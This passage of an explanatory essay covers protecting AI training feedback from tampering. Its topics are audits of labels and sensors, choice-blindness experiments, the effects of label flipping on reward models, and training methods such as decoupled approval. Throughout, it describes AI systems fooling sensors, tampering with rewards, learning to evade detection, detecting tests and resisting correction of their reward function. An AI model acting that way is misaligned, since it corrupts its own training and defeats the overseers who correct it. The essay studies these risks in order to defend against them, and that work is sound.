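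An AI developer could do the same with a robot's cameras, by signing a copy of the signal beside the sensor and sending it to a server that the AI system cannot control. But the AI system would then see the same readings as the reward software, and could learn what those readings fail to show. The IAEA likewise recognises that an operator can defeat an instrument more easily if he knows exactly how it performs or can see its data. Separate cameras would deny the AI system that information, but they would also let it fool the reward software without blinding itself, as the gridworld with fake diamonds illustrated.

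When inspector and host distrust each other, they can examine the instrument together before it goes into use. The inspector looks for anything that could falsify a reading, and the host for anything that could record its secrets. Researchers on nuclear disarmament have also proposed choosing the equipment at random. Suppose the host supplies ten identical instruments. The inspector picks one to use and four others to take away and dismantle. If the host has altered k of the ten, it succeeds only if the instrument in use is altered and the four dismantled ones are not:

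P(success) = (k / 10) × C(10 − k, 4) / C(9, 4)

Altering one instrument gives the host a 10% chance of success, altering two gives 11%, and altering three gives 8%. If the host alters seven or more and the inspector uses one of them, the inspector is certain to dismantle another altered one. Without the dismantling, the host could alter all ten and always succeed.

Like the typewriter figures, these odds assume perfect inspection. The method would work for a developer buying cameras from a supplier it did not fully trust, but not against a flaw like Nikon's, which the developer could easily overlook in every camera it opened.

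An 11% chance of success may be low enough to deter a state, since being caught even once could be very damaging. The same odds are much less reassuring against an AI system in training, which may try something thousands of times. If one attempt in nine earned a reward, training could reinforce the behaviour. The developer would have to penalise the failed attempts heavily, and the penalties might teach the system to avoid detection rather than to stop trying.

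### When more sensors help

Suppose three cameras watch the shelf, and each has a 10% chance of showing a cup that isn't there. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three show the false cup is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that the cameras share a weakness, such as a common piece of software, that has a 1% chance of fooling all of them together. Let c be that chance, and let q be the chance that a camera fails for reasons of its own when the shared weakness has not come into play. Then for n cameras

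P(all fooled) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

To keep each camera's total failure rate at 10%, q has to be about 9.1%.

| Cameras | All fooled, if failures are independent | All fooled, with a 1% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

With the shared weakness, adding a third camera helps a little, and adding a fourth and fifth hardly helps at all. The chance never falls below 1%, however many cameras the developer adds.

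These probabilities describe accidents, and an adversary would make failures more likely. An AI system trying to get the reward would look for the weakness the sensors share and use it every time. Five cameras of the same model on the same wall would all show the same plastic cup. If one server collected all five signals, an agent with administrator rights on it could change them together.

The developer would do better with a camera, a scale under the shelf and a sensor in the robot's gripper, all from different manufacturers and connected to different computers. The scale would show that a photograph of a cup is too light, and the camera would show that a weight on the scale doesn't look like a cup. This makes deception harder but not impossible. The three measurements in the diamond dataset also recorded different properties, but the robber and protector together falsified all three.

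Requiring every sensor to agree also rejects some genuine successes. If each of three sensors independently misses a real cup 5% of the time, at least one will miss it in about 14% of cases. The developer could withhold the reward when the sensors disagree and have a person check the shelf in a sample of those cases.

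## Would people notice if their feedback were changed?

If a labeller chose B but the confirmation device shows "A preferred", the device protects her label only if she reads the screen, remembers her choice, and refuses to confirm. Experiments suggest that most people would approve the wrong label unless somebody told them to check it and gave them something written to check it against.

### Choice blindness

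In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

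Participants pointed out 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. When they defended choices they had not made, they were as confident and detailed as when they defended their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

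People can also fail to notice changes to their stated opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

A Singaporean experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, came closer to labelling work because participants used a computer and typed their reasons. They noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. They also came to like the faces the computer had presented as their choices, though this lasted minutes, not days.

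### Fifty labellers and 200 swaps

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Half of the comparisons were followed by a new page that presented an answer as the one they had selected and asked for their reasons. On four of these pages, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not label the answer A or B or show the other answer beside it.

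Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant compared explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The reasons people gave matched the substituted answer in 42 cases. In 69 cases they matched the original choice, although the participant had not objected. In another 71 they were too vague to match either answer (for example, "Good response. I like it").

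The experiment tests whether people notice when a page displays a false record of their choice. Many labelling pages move on to the next question after a click without displaying the recorded choice. If a labeller's mouse or browser changed her choice on such a page, she would not see the false record.

The 9% is a rough figure for one page design. Wu worked alone, with a small sample of online workers, and used AI models to decide which written reasons counted as objections. Professional labelling pages often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. Having to write reasons might make people more attentive or more willing to go along with a swap. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication.

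Replacing labellers with AI judges would not reliably solve the problem. Wu told 15 AI models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed that reasoning and left only the choice, six models still corrected nearly every false claim, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of them, up from 1.5%.

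### Noticing without saying so

People in these experiments may notice more than they report. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose between photographs on a computer, and swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs. Participants identified more than four-fifths of the swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they did not report.

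Ten participants never reported a swap, and nine of them said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others assumed they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. An extra chance to win a voucher made no clear difference to how often people reported swaps.

Wu's results partly fit this explanation. Besides the 69 sets of reasons that matched the original choice, nine participants who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that the distinction doesn't matter in practice, because a labeller who notices and stays silent leaves the same wrong label as one who doesn't notice. Wu is right about the label, but the two cases need different remedies. A button marked "I did not choose this", with a promise that using it won't count against her, could help a labeller who notices and stays silent, but not one who doesn't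 notice.

The higher reporting rate in Grassi and colleagues' experiment also depended on repetition. Only ten of the 41 participants reported the first swap, although 31 later identified it, and reports became more common as the swaps continued. If someone altered a labeller's choices only occasionally, the labeller would be in much the same position as those participants at the first swap.

### What helped voters check

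Some American voters use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints their choices on paper. They are supposed to check the printout before scanning it. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two Michigan libraries, with machines that changed the voter's choice in one of the 13 contests on every printed ballot. They told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine.

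Without extra help, 40% of participants looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. In a survey afterwards, 7.8% correctly identified it. The researchers also tried several kinds of help:

| Help given | Participants | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
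| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A written list of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A written list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Only the last combination produced a statistically significant rise in reports. The sign and the early reminder made no clear difference, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group did not notice the sign. After hearing that the paper was the official record, nearly everyone looked at it, but few found the error without the list to compare it with.

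Participants may have checked the list carefully because the researchers had generated it at random and the names were unfamiliar. Voters might be less careful with a list of their own preferences.

Other experiments suggest that the main problem is that people don't check. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) concludes that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022) reports that participants who had to compare their ballots with a list made only four errors in 1,440 contests. Real voters rarely check that carefully. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study at a real polling place, where half the voters did not inspect their printouts and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests.

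Someone who approves an AI agent's riskiest actions could use the same method as the voters with lists. With a written payment request, she could check the amount and recipient against the text on her confirmation device before pressing the button. A labeller comparing answers has no such record to check against, because she forms each preference as she reads.

### Counting the complaints

Even a low reporting rate can expose widespread tampering, because many people get a chance to object. Let d be the share of altered labels that labellers notice, report and correct. For every altered label that survives, the developer should then receive

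complaints = d / (1 − d)

If labellers caught altered labels at Wu's rate of 9%, someone who wanted 1,000 altered labels to survive would set off about 99 complaints. This estimate assumes that each labeller sees a record of her choice and that the tamperer can't tell who is likely to check.

Bernhard and colleagues applied a similar model to elections and got much less reassuring results. In a contest with a margin of 0.5%, machines could change the winner while fewer than one voter in 5,000 complained. Officials would hesitate to rerun an election over so few complaints. A developer can act on much weaker evidence than officials can, because replacing a batch of labels costs far less than holding another election.

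The developer needs someone to count complaints across all labellers, because each complaint on its own looks like a labeller's mistake. People may not complain if they blame themselves. Of the 44 voters who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey, five thought it could have been their own mistake.

### Asking the labeller again

A developer could also show labellers some of the same pairs again later and check whether the labels match. But honest people often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

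Suppose somebody has flipped 10% of a developer's labels, and labellers repeat their original choice 68% of the time when asked again. Flipped labels would then cause mismatches between the stored label and the new answer in 6.8% of all cases (0.10 × 0.68), and changes of mind would cause them in 28.8% (0.90 × 0.32). Only about one mismatch in five would come from a flipped label.

Ratings on a scale can be even less stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a dataset of judgements about harm, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Tampering that changed a few verdicts would be hard to distinguish from this inconsistency.

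### How many flipped labels does it take?

Labellers don't reliably catch changes, so it matters how many a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, flipped a random share of the labels, and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Both are small by current standards.

Wu tested the models on 8,552 further comparisons with unaltered labels. Pairwise accuracy, the usual quality measure, is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. The reward margin is the average difference between the preferred answer's score and the other answer's. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But flipping 16.3% halved its reward margin, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's.

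The reward model's formula helps to explain the difference. If a share p of the correct labels favours answer B, and somebody flips a random share f of all labels, the share favouring B becomes

p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

The middle column below shows what this does to B's lead in the earlier example, where 80% of the correct labels favoured B.

| Labels flipped | B's fitted lead | Fall in accuracy of Wu's smaller model |
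|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

B's lead halves when about 22% of the labels are wrong, but B stays ahead until half are wrong. A narrow lead counts the same as a wide one when measuring accuracy, so accuracy hardly changes while the reward model loses much of what it learned.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's smaller model changed its preference on about 11% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

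In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found a similar pattern on four public datasets, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards one half.

To see whether a weaker margin mattered, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the chosen answers. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% it disappeared. But the reward model trained on 50% flipped labels still gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

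Wu did not train a language model with the damaged reward models, but other researchers have measured how noisy labels affect the trained system. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that ten extra points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation, which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%.

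Someone flipping labels at random would therefore have to change a great many. Flipping a tenth of the labels in Wu's dataset, about 16,000, did only moderate damage.

### When somebody chooses which labels to flip

The result changes when the flips are not random. When Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, most of the reward margin remained, but flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly eliminated it. A plausible reason is that a model can learn to prefer a sensible answer to nonsense from many other labels, but has fewer from which to learn any particular fine distinction.

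People may also be least likely to object to a swap when the choice was close. Participants in the Singaporean experiment and in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment reported more swaps when they had been surer of their choice. Wu did not test this on labellers.

Both of Wu's rules were simple, and neither aimed at a particular change in behaviour. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models with preference data corrupted to produce such changes. The effect grew with the share of corrupted data, and larger models were not always more resistant. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the word "AI", skewing only 5% of the pairs was enough. There is therefore no single percentage of corrupted data that is safe.

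Small changes can also matter outside training. MIT's *Study* (2026) describes research on public rankings of language models, which rely on users' votes. Removing a tiny fraction of the votes could change which model came first.

Training methods can limit the damage from altered feedback. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that removes the comparisons whose labels would do the most harm if flipped, or gives them less weight. The method doesn't need to identify the altered labels, but the developer has to assume a maximum number of them and loses some good data. The mathematical guarantees cover a simplified class of models, and the tests on more complex ones are preliminary.

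Ordinary accuracy tests are particularly poor at revealing targeted label flips. Wu kept the test labels clean, but a developer usually sets aside part of the same dataset for testing. If somebody flipped every label on one topic, the test labels on that topic would be wrong too, so a reward model that learned the wrong preference would score well.

Wu recounts that people found a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, only by inspecting the data by hand months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

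Wu could detect random flips in even 10% of labels by training several reward models on the suspect labels and comparing them statistically with models trained on clean labels. A developer can do the same only if it already has labels it trusts from a source other than the suspect channel.

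## How can feedback be checked without trusting the device?

Elections pose a similar problem. Some voting machines store votes only in their own memory, so a recount just reads the same memory again and officials have nothing else to check the total against. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes a standard for avoiding this. A voting system is software independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result.

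A system can meet this standard even if its software is incorrect. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, considers it effectively impossible to prove that software as complex as a voting system's is correct, and recommends instead: "Verify the election results, not the voting system". His test is to imagine an adversary who can secretly replace any of the system's software. If the adversary could then rig an election without risking detection, the system depends on its software.

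Rivest also distinguishes weak from strong software independence. With the weak kind, officials can detect a wrong result but may have to hold the election again. With the strong kind, they can also correct it, for example by counting paper ballots by hand.

### Risk-limiting audits

Paper ballots help only if somebody compares them with the machines' results. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain how officials can do this without counting every ballot. Officials check randomly drawn ballots by hand and stop once they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the announced winner actually lost.

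In one version, officials compare each paper ballot they draw with the machine's reading of the same ballot. If they find no mismatches, then for a risk limit of 10% they can stop after

n = 4.8 / m

ballots, where m is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast. If 10,000 people vote and the winner leads by 4,000 to 3,500, m is 5% and officials need to check 96 ballots. A mismatch makes the audit longer. If the machine gave the winner a ballot that was really for the runner-up, for example, officials have to check another 140.

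When Merced County, California, audited its 2011 election, its voting machines could not report how they had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read images of all 7,120 ballots. The organisers put those readings online before the audit so anyone could check that they did not change later. Four people each contributed two digits to a random number that determined which ballots to check. All 198 ballots in the sample matched their published readings.

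### From ballots to labels

Each part of this process has a counterpart in human feedback:

| Election | Human feedback |
|---|---|
| A vote | A label |
| The paper ballot | An independent record, which the labeller makes at the moment of choice |
| The machine count | The training set |
| The winner | The answers that the reward model learns to prefer |
| A full hand count | A comparison of every label with its independent record |

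Suppose a labeller clicks on answer B and also writes "4127 B" on a numbered sheet of paper. If altered firmware in her mouse turns the click into an A, the sheet still shows B, and anyone who compares it with the recorded answer will find the mismatch. The same comparison would also expose a change made to the answer in the operating system, the network or the database. The sheet therefore protects against faulty hardware as well as software, which goes beyond Rivest's definition.

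The labeller should make this record herself. If her computer prints a slip for her to check, an error on the slip will remain unless she notices it. Lindeman and Stark prefer hand-marked ballots for this reason. A confirmation device that displays a label and asks her to accept it has the same weakness. A separate keypad on which she enters her choice again would not depend on her noticing a wrong label.

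Feedback is easier to check than votes in one respect, because a developer can number every label and trace it to a person and a device. Ballots are secret, and some places forbid officials from putting identifiers on individual ballots.

The "result" of a training set is harder to define than an election's, because a reward model learns many preferences at once. A developer could treat each topic as a small election. If 80% of labels on a topic favour one kind of answer, its lead is 60 percentage points, and the developer would need 4.8 / 0.6 = 8 checks. But those checks would only confirm which kind of answer most labellers preferred. Flipped labels weaken a preference long before they reverse it, so a developer will usually want to know how many labels someone has altered.

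The developer also needs an independent count of labels, because otherwise someone could delete labels unnoticed. Rivest makes a similar point about the electronic lists that polling stations use to record who has voted. If such a list leaves no paper record, officials must trust its software for the number of ballots there should be.

An independent record doesn't help if something misleads the labeller before she chooses. Rivest excludes this from his definition, giving the example of a screen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter. Similarly, if a labelling page swaps the two answers on the screen, both of the labeller's records will show the same wrong preference.

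Approvals need a different procedure, since finding a false approval a week later doesn't undo the action. The system that carries out the action should wait until both records of the approval have arrived and match.

### How many labels to check

Let p be the share of labels that somebody has altered, and let q be the chance that a check recognises an altered label. One random check then finds an alteration with probability pq, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − pq)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration, the developer needs

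n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pq)

Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, derives this formula for perfect checks, where q = 1. He also gives a shortcut called the Rule of Three, which is to check about 3 / p items, enough that you would expect to find three bad ones. This sample size barely depends on the size of the dataset, as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample.

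In practice, q depends on what the checker compares:

| Share of labels altered | Exact comparison of two records (q = 100%) | Person comparing a printout with a written list (q = 99%) | Labeller confirming from memory (q = 9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | 332 |
| 1% | 299 | 302 | 3,328 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,025 | 33,285 |

The 99% comes from Kortum's experiment, in which participants missed three of roughly 220 altered contests. They took almost four minutes to check the 40 contests on the longer ballots, or about six seconds each. At that rate, one person with the records at hand could do 302 checks in half an hour. The 9% is the share of swaps that labellers noticed in Wu's experiment.

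Developers should therefore compare records with records, and not with anyone's memory. Relying on memory multiplies the work by about 11.

If both records are digital, a program can compare every label, so the developer doesn't need a sample. That program might be faulty, but anyone who has both records can repeat the comparison with a different program on another computer. Sampling is more useful for paper records, which somebody has to fetch and read.

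A clean sample doesn't rule out tampering. If 299 checks find no errors, the developer has good evidence that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, but in a dataset of 160,000 labels, more than 1,000 could still have been altered.

### Keeping the records independent

A second record protects the first only if no single fault or person can change both. A keypad is not independent if it plugs into the computer it is supposed to check, nor are two databases if they have the same administrator. A supplier that provides both the labels and the paper sheets could falsify them together.

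Buying the two recording systems from different companies helps, but Rivest (2008) doubted that this would be enough for elections. He thought that it would be difficult to require and that each system would still depend on its own software. A written sheet is better because it has so little in common with a computer. An AI agent with administrator rights on two servers could change the labels on both, but not a sheet in a locked cabinet. It could change a scan of the sheet, so auditors should check the paper itself.

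Someone also has to protect the paper. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit may be "mere theater" unless officials have convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or removed ballots. They recommend a manifest that lists how many ballots are in each batch. A developer could keep a similar list of its sheets and require two people from different teams to be present whenever anyone handles them. Before drawing a sample, the developer should also give an outside organisation a hash of the training set. This serves the same purpose as Merced's website, because nobody could then quietly correct altered labels after learning which ones the auditors would check.

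### When someone alters only a few labels

Rivest (2006) assumes that an adversary will alter as few items as will achieve the goal, and small numbers are hard to find. His adjusted formula for a set of N items, of which b are bad, is

n = N × (1 − e^(−3/b))

To have a 95% chance of finding one of ten altered labels among 100,000, a developer would need to check about 26,000.

Flipping ten ordinary labels would probably have little effect on a reward model. A more realistic danger is that someone targets a single topic. Suppose the 100,000 labels cover 50 topics equally, and someone flips 5% of the labels on one of them. That is 100 labels, or 0.1% of the dataset, so a sample drawn from all the labels would need 2,995 checks, while a sample drawn only from the affected topic would need 59.

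The developer doesn't know in advance which topic to check, though, and checking 59 labels on each of the 50 topics would take 2,950 checks. Dividing the sample by topic saves work only if the developer can identify the topics where tampering would do the most harm, such as medical advice or the AI system's willingness to be switched off. It would also make sense to check more of the close choices, because flipping those did the most damage in Wu's experiments.

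### Checks that nobody can predict

A developer could plant test items by having a tester make a prescribed choice on a labeller's computer, then look up what the database recorded. Unlike comparing records afterwards, this doesn't require a second record of ordinary labels.

*They may look and look, yet not see* (Stark and Xie, 2019) examined the same method for machines that print voters' ballots. If a machine altered 1% of ballots at random, 300 tests would give a 95% chance of catching it. But a machine can serve only about 140 voters a day, so that many tests would leave no time for voters to use it. Malicious software would also have no reason to choose ballots at random, and could alter only certain ones, such as those of people who used large type or another language, or who voted very slowly. Even under optimistic assumptions, Stark and Xie counted about six million ways of using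 such a machine.

Testing on a fixed schedule or on dedicated machines makes evasion even easier. Stark and Xie compare this to the Dieselgate scandal, in which cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Rivest (2008) adds that a dishonest tester could secretly signal to the software that it was being tested.

A labelling company could make its tests look more like ordinary work by having its labellers carry them out. A labeller might receive a sealed paper list telling her to choose A on items 12, 40 and 77, whatever she thinks of the answers. Her computer would receive input from the usual person, working at the usual speed on real items. The developer would have to remove those labels before training and allow for mistakes, since some voters did not stick to the list of candidates that Bernhard and colleagues gave them.

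Comparing records afterwards is harder to evade, because the auditors can roll dice to choose the sample after the labels are fixed, when it is too late for malicious software to avoid altering the ones they will check. To save effort, a developer could ask labellers to write down only some of their choices, but it should make each request only after the computer has sent the label. Otherwise, the software could detect the request and leave that label alone.

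### Telling tampering from honest mistakes

An independent record has to describe the same judgement as the label, so a second person's opinion cannot serve as one. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the public dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so tampering with a few percent of the labels would go unnoticed among honest disagreements. If a labeller writes down her own choice within seconds of clicking, that record should match the label far more often.

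Some mismatches will still occur because people write the wrong letter or skip a line. The developer can estimate how often by having some labellers work on computers it has inspected thoroughly, and then look for mismatches above that rate.

Stark and Xie's results show why it's hard to rely on complaints for this purpose. Some voters ask for a new ballot even when the machine works, so officials would have to notice a small increase over the usual number. Suppose that 0.5% of voters normally ask for a new ballot, machines alter 0.5% of ballots, and 7% of affected voters notice. Officials would need 451,411 voters to keep the chances of a missed problem and a false alarm to 5% each. If the usual rate were 1.5%, they would need about 1.3 million. These figures are optimistic because they assume that officials know the usual rate exactly.

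If records are compared exactly, 598 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration at the same 0.5% rate. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because the checks will also find accidental writing errors. But unlike a rise in complaints, each mismatch identifies a particular label that an investigator can examine.

The pattern of mismatches also helps distinguish tampering from honest slips. Slips should be scattered across labellers and devices, so a cluster on one computer is suspicious. Slips should also go in both directions. If they are equally likely to help or hurt a company's product, the chance that all ten out of ten would help it is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

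### What to do after finding an alteration

The sample will contain only a few of the altered labels. The developer should therefore set aside every label that passed through the same device or server since its last clean check and compare them all with their independent records, as in a full hand count. If a label has a sheet, the developer can restore the correct label from it, as in a strongly software-independent election. Otherwise, the developer has to discard the label or collect a new one, which someone may also alter if it passes through the same equipment.

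The developer should stop training on labels from the suspect channel at once, even before anyone knows the cause. A false alarm wastes some time, but a delay lets the models learn from more altered labels. The developer should set the labels aside rather than delete them, because someone could fake the evidence of tampering. Stark and Xie point out that people could legally undermine an election by encouraging voters to spoil their ballots. Similarly, a dishonest labeller could write the wrong letters on her sheet to make good labels look altered.

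A model trained on altered labels is still affected by them after the database is corrected. The developer needs to return to a version of the reward model saved before it was trained on the first altered label, retrain it on the corrected data, and do the same for any AI system trained on its scores. This works only if the developer has kept old versions and a list of the labels used to train each one. Because retraining a large system is expensive, people will be tempted to argue that the damage was minor. The developer should decide in advance how much tampering requires retraining and who makes that decision.

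It should also keep the evidence, including the suspect device, both sets of records and the logs. The person or AI agent that administered the device should have no access to this evidence.

### A published standard for labelling

China has a recommended national standard for some of this work, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers preference labels and lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, among the risks.

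Under the standard, a labelling platform must keep logs detailed enough to trace what happened to the data. The person who labels an item may not review it. For manual checks, the organisation randomly selects labellers who did not work on the batch to examine a random sample of it. Whenever someone corrects a label, the organisation must record the old and new versions, who made each and when. If more than 5% of the labels meant to make a model safer fail their check, the whole batch is void. Assessors also perform typical actions on the platform to see whether it logs them accurately.

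These rules would help an investigator, but they do not require a record independent of the platform. If the platform stored A when the labeller chose B, its log could also show A. The reviewers might not notice, because they check whether labels follow the rules, and a flipped preference between two acceptable answers might pass. The 5% limit applies to labels that fail a safety check for any reason, so it is not a limit on tampering.

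SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), an earlier draft of the standard, barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same labelling task. The final version separates only labellers from reviewers, so someone can still settle disputes over items they labelled themselves. AI developers including Baidu helped to draft the final standard, and companies may go further than it requires.

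## Can training remove the reason to tamper?

A system that gains nothing by altering a labeller's mouse has no instrumental reason to alter it, even if doing so would be easy. Several training designs try to create this situation by changing how the system learns from its feedback, without changing the mouse, the computer or the server.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

One remedy for reward function tampering, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents able to rewrite their own code. At time k, the agent predicts what each plan would do to the world and scores those predictions with the reward function it has now:

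ordinary agent: sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t

current-reward-function agent: sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t

If the agent's present reward function counts diamonds, a plan to make rocks count tomorrow earns nothing extra today.

However, the agent's later actions will follow whichever reward function is running by then. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its current reward function, even a wrong one. In the gridworld where the program starts by rewarding rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct the weights, and collects rocks. A second version plans as if its current reward function would also govern all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the weights, and it collects diamonds as intended.

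Which of the two versions is better depends on whether the developer is more worried about accidental changes to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. The second version seems better for an AI system that learns from labels, because people often need to correct their feedback.

Both versions assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption could fail if, for example, the agent changed its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate. The first version also assumes that the agent can't learn anything useful about the world from the user's corrections. Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice. The method also doesn't address false inputs, such as a picture taped to a camera lens, which need a separate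 remedy.

Another approach is to have the agent treat corrections as evidence about what the designers want. In the gridworld, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it may want more, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcibly interrogate the user. If its assumptions about how people give feedback are wrong, it may also dismiss a genuine correction.

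### Judging one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a different kind of feedback, in which a supervisor scores how desirable an action is overall, including its likely long-term effects. Because the score includes those effects, the agent only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step.

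The agent still has a reason to tamper if an action can raise the score that action receives. A person could score every action before the agent takes it, so that tampering would come too late to affect the score. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

Decoupled approval avoids the wait:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities.
2. It takes one of them.
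3. The supervisor scores the other.
4. Training makes the scored action more or less likely, according to the score.

Suppose an agent can either collect apples, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. If the agent does each half the time, the average scores are:

| Method | Average score for collecting apples | Average score for tampering |
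|---|---|---|
| The supervisor scores the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled approval, if tampering raises only the scores given to tampering | 1 | 5 |

In the second row, tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores, so collecting apples stays ahead by 1. The mathematical guarantee assumes this kind of corruption, which adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor is scoring. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. In the third row, the assumption fails because of what they call a "self-aggrandizing" action. Even then, the average score for tampering would fall below 1 if the agent tampered less than a tenth of the time. They therefore suspect the method may work more widely than they can prove, provided such actions are rare to begin with.

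They tested the method in REALab, where the agent receives its feedback through blocks that it can push. The agent collected small apples worth 1 each and a large one, worth 10, behind a locked door. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They used two standard learning methods: policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly, and Q-learning, which estimates each action's value.

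| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
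| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

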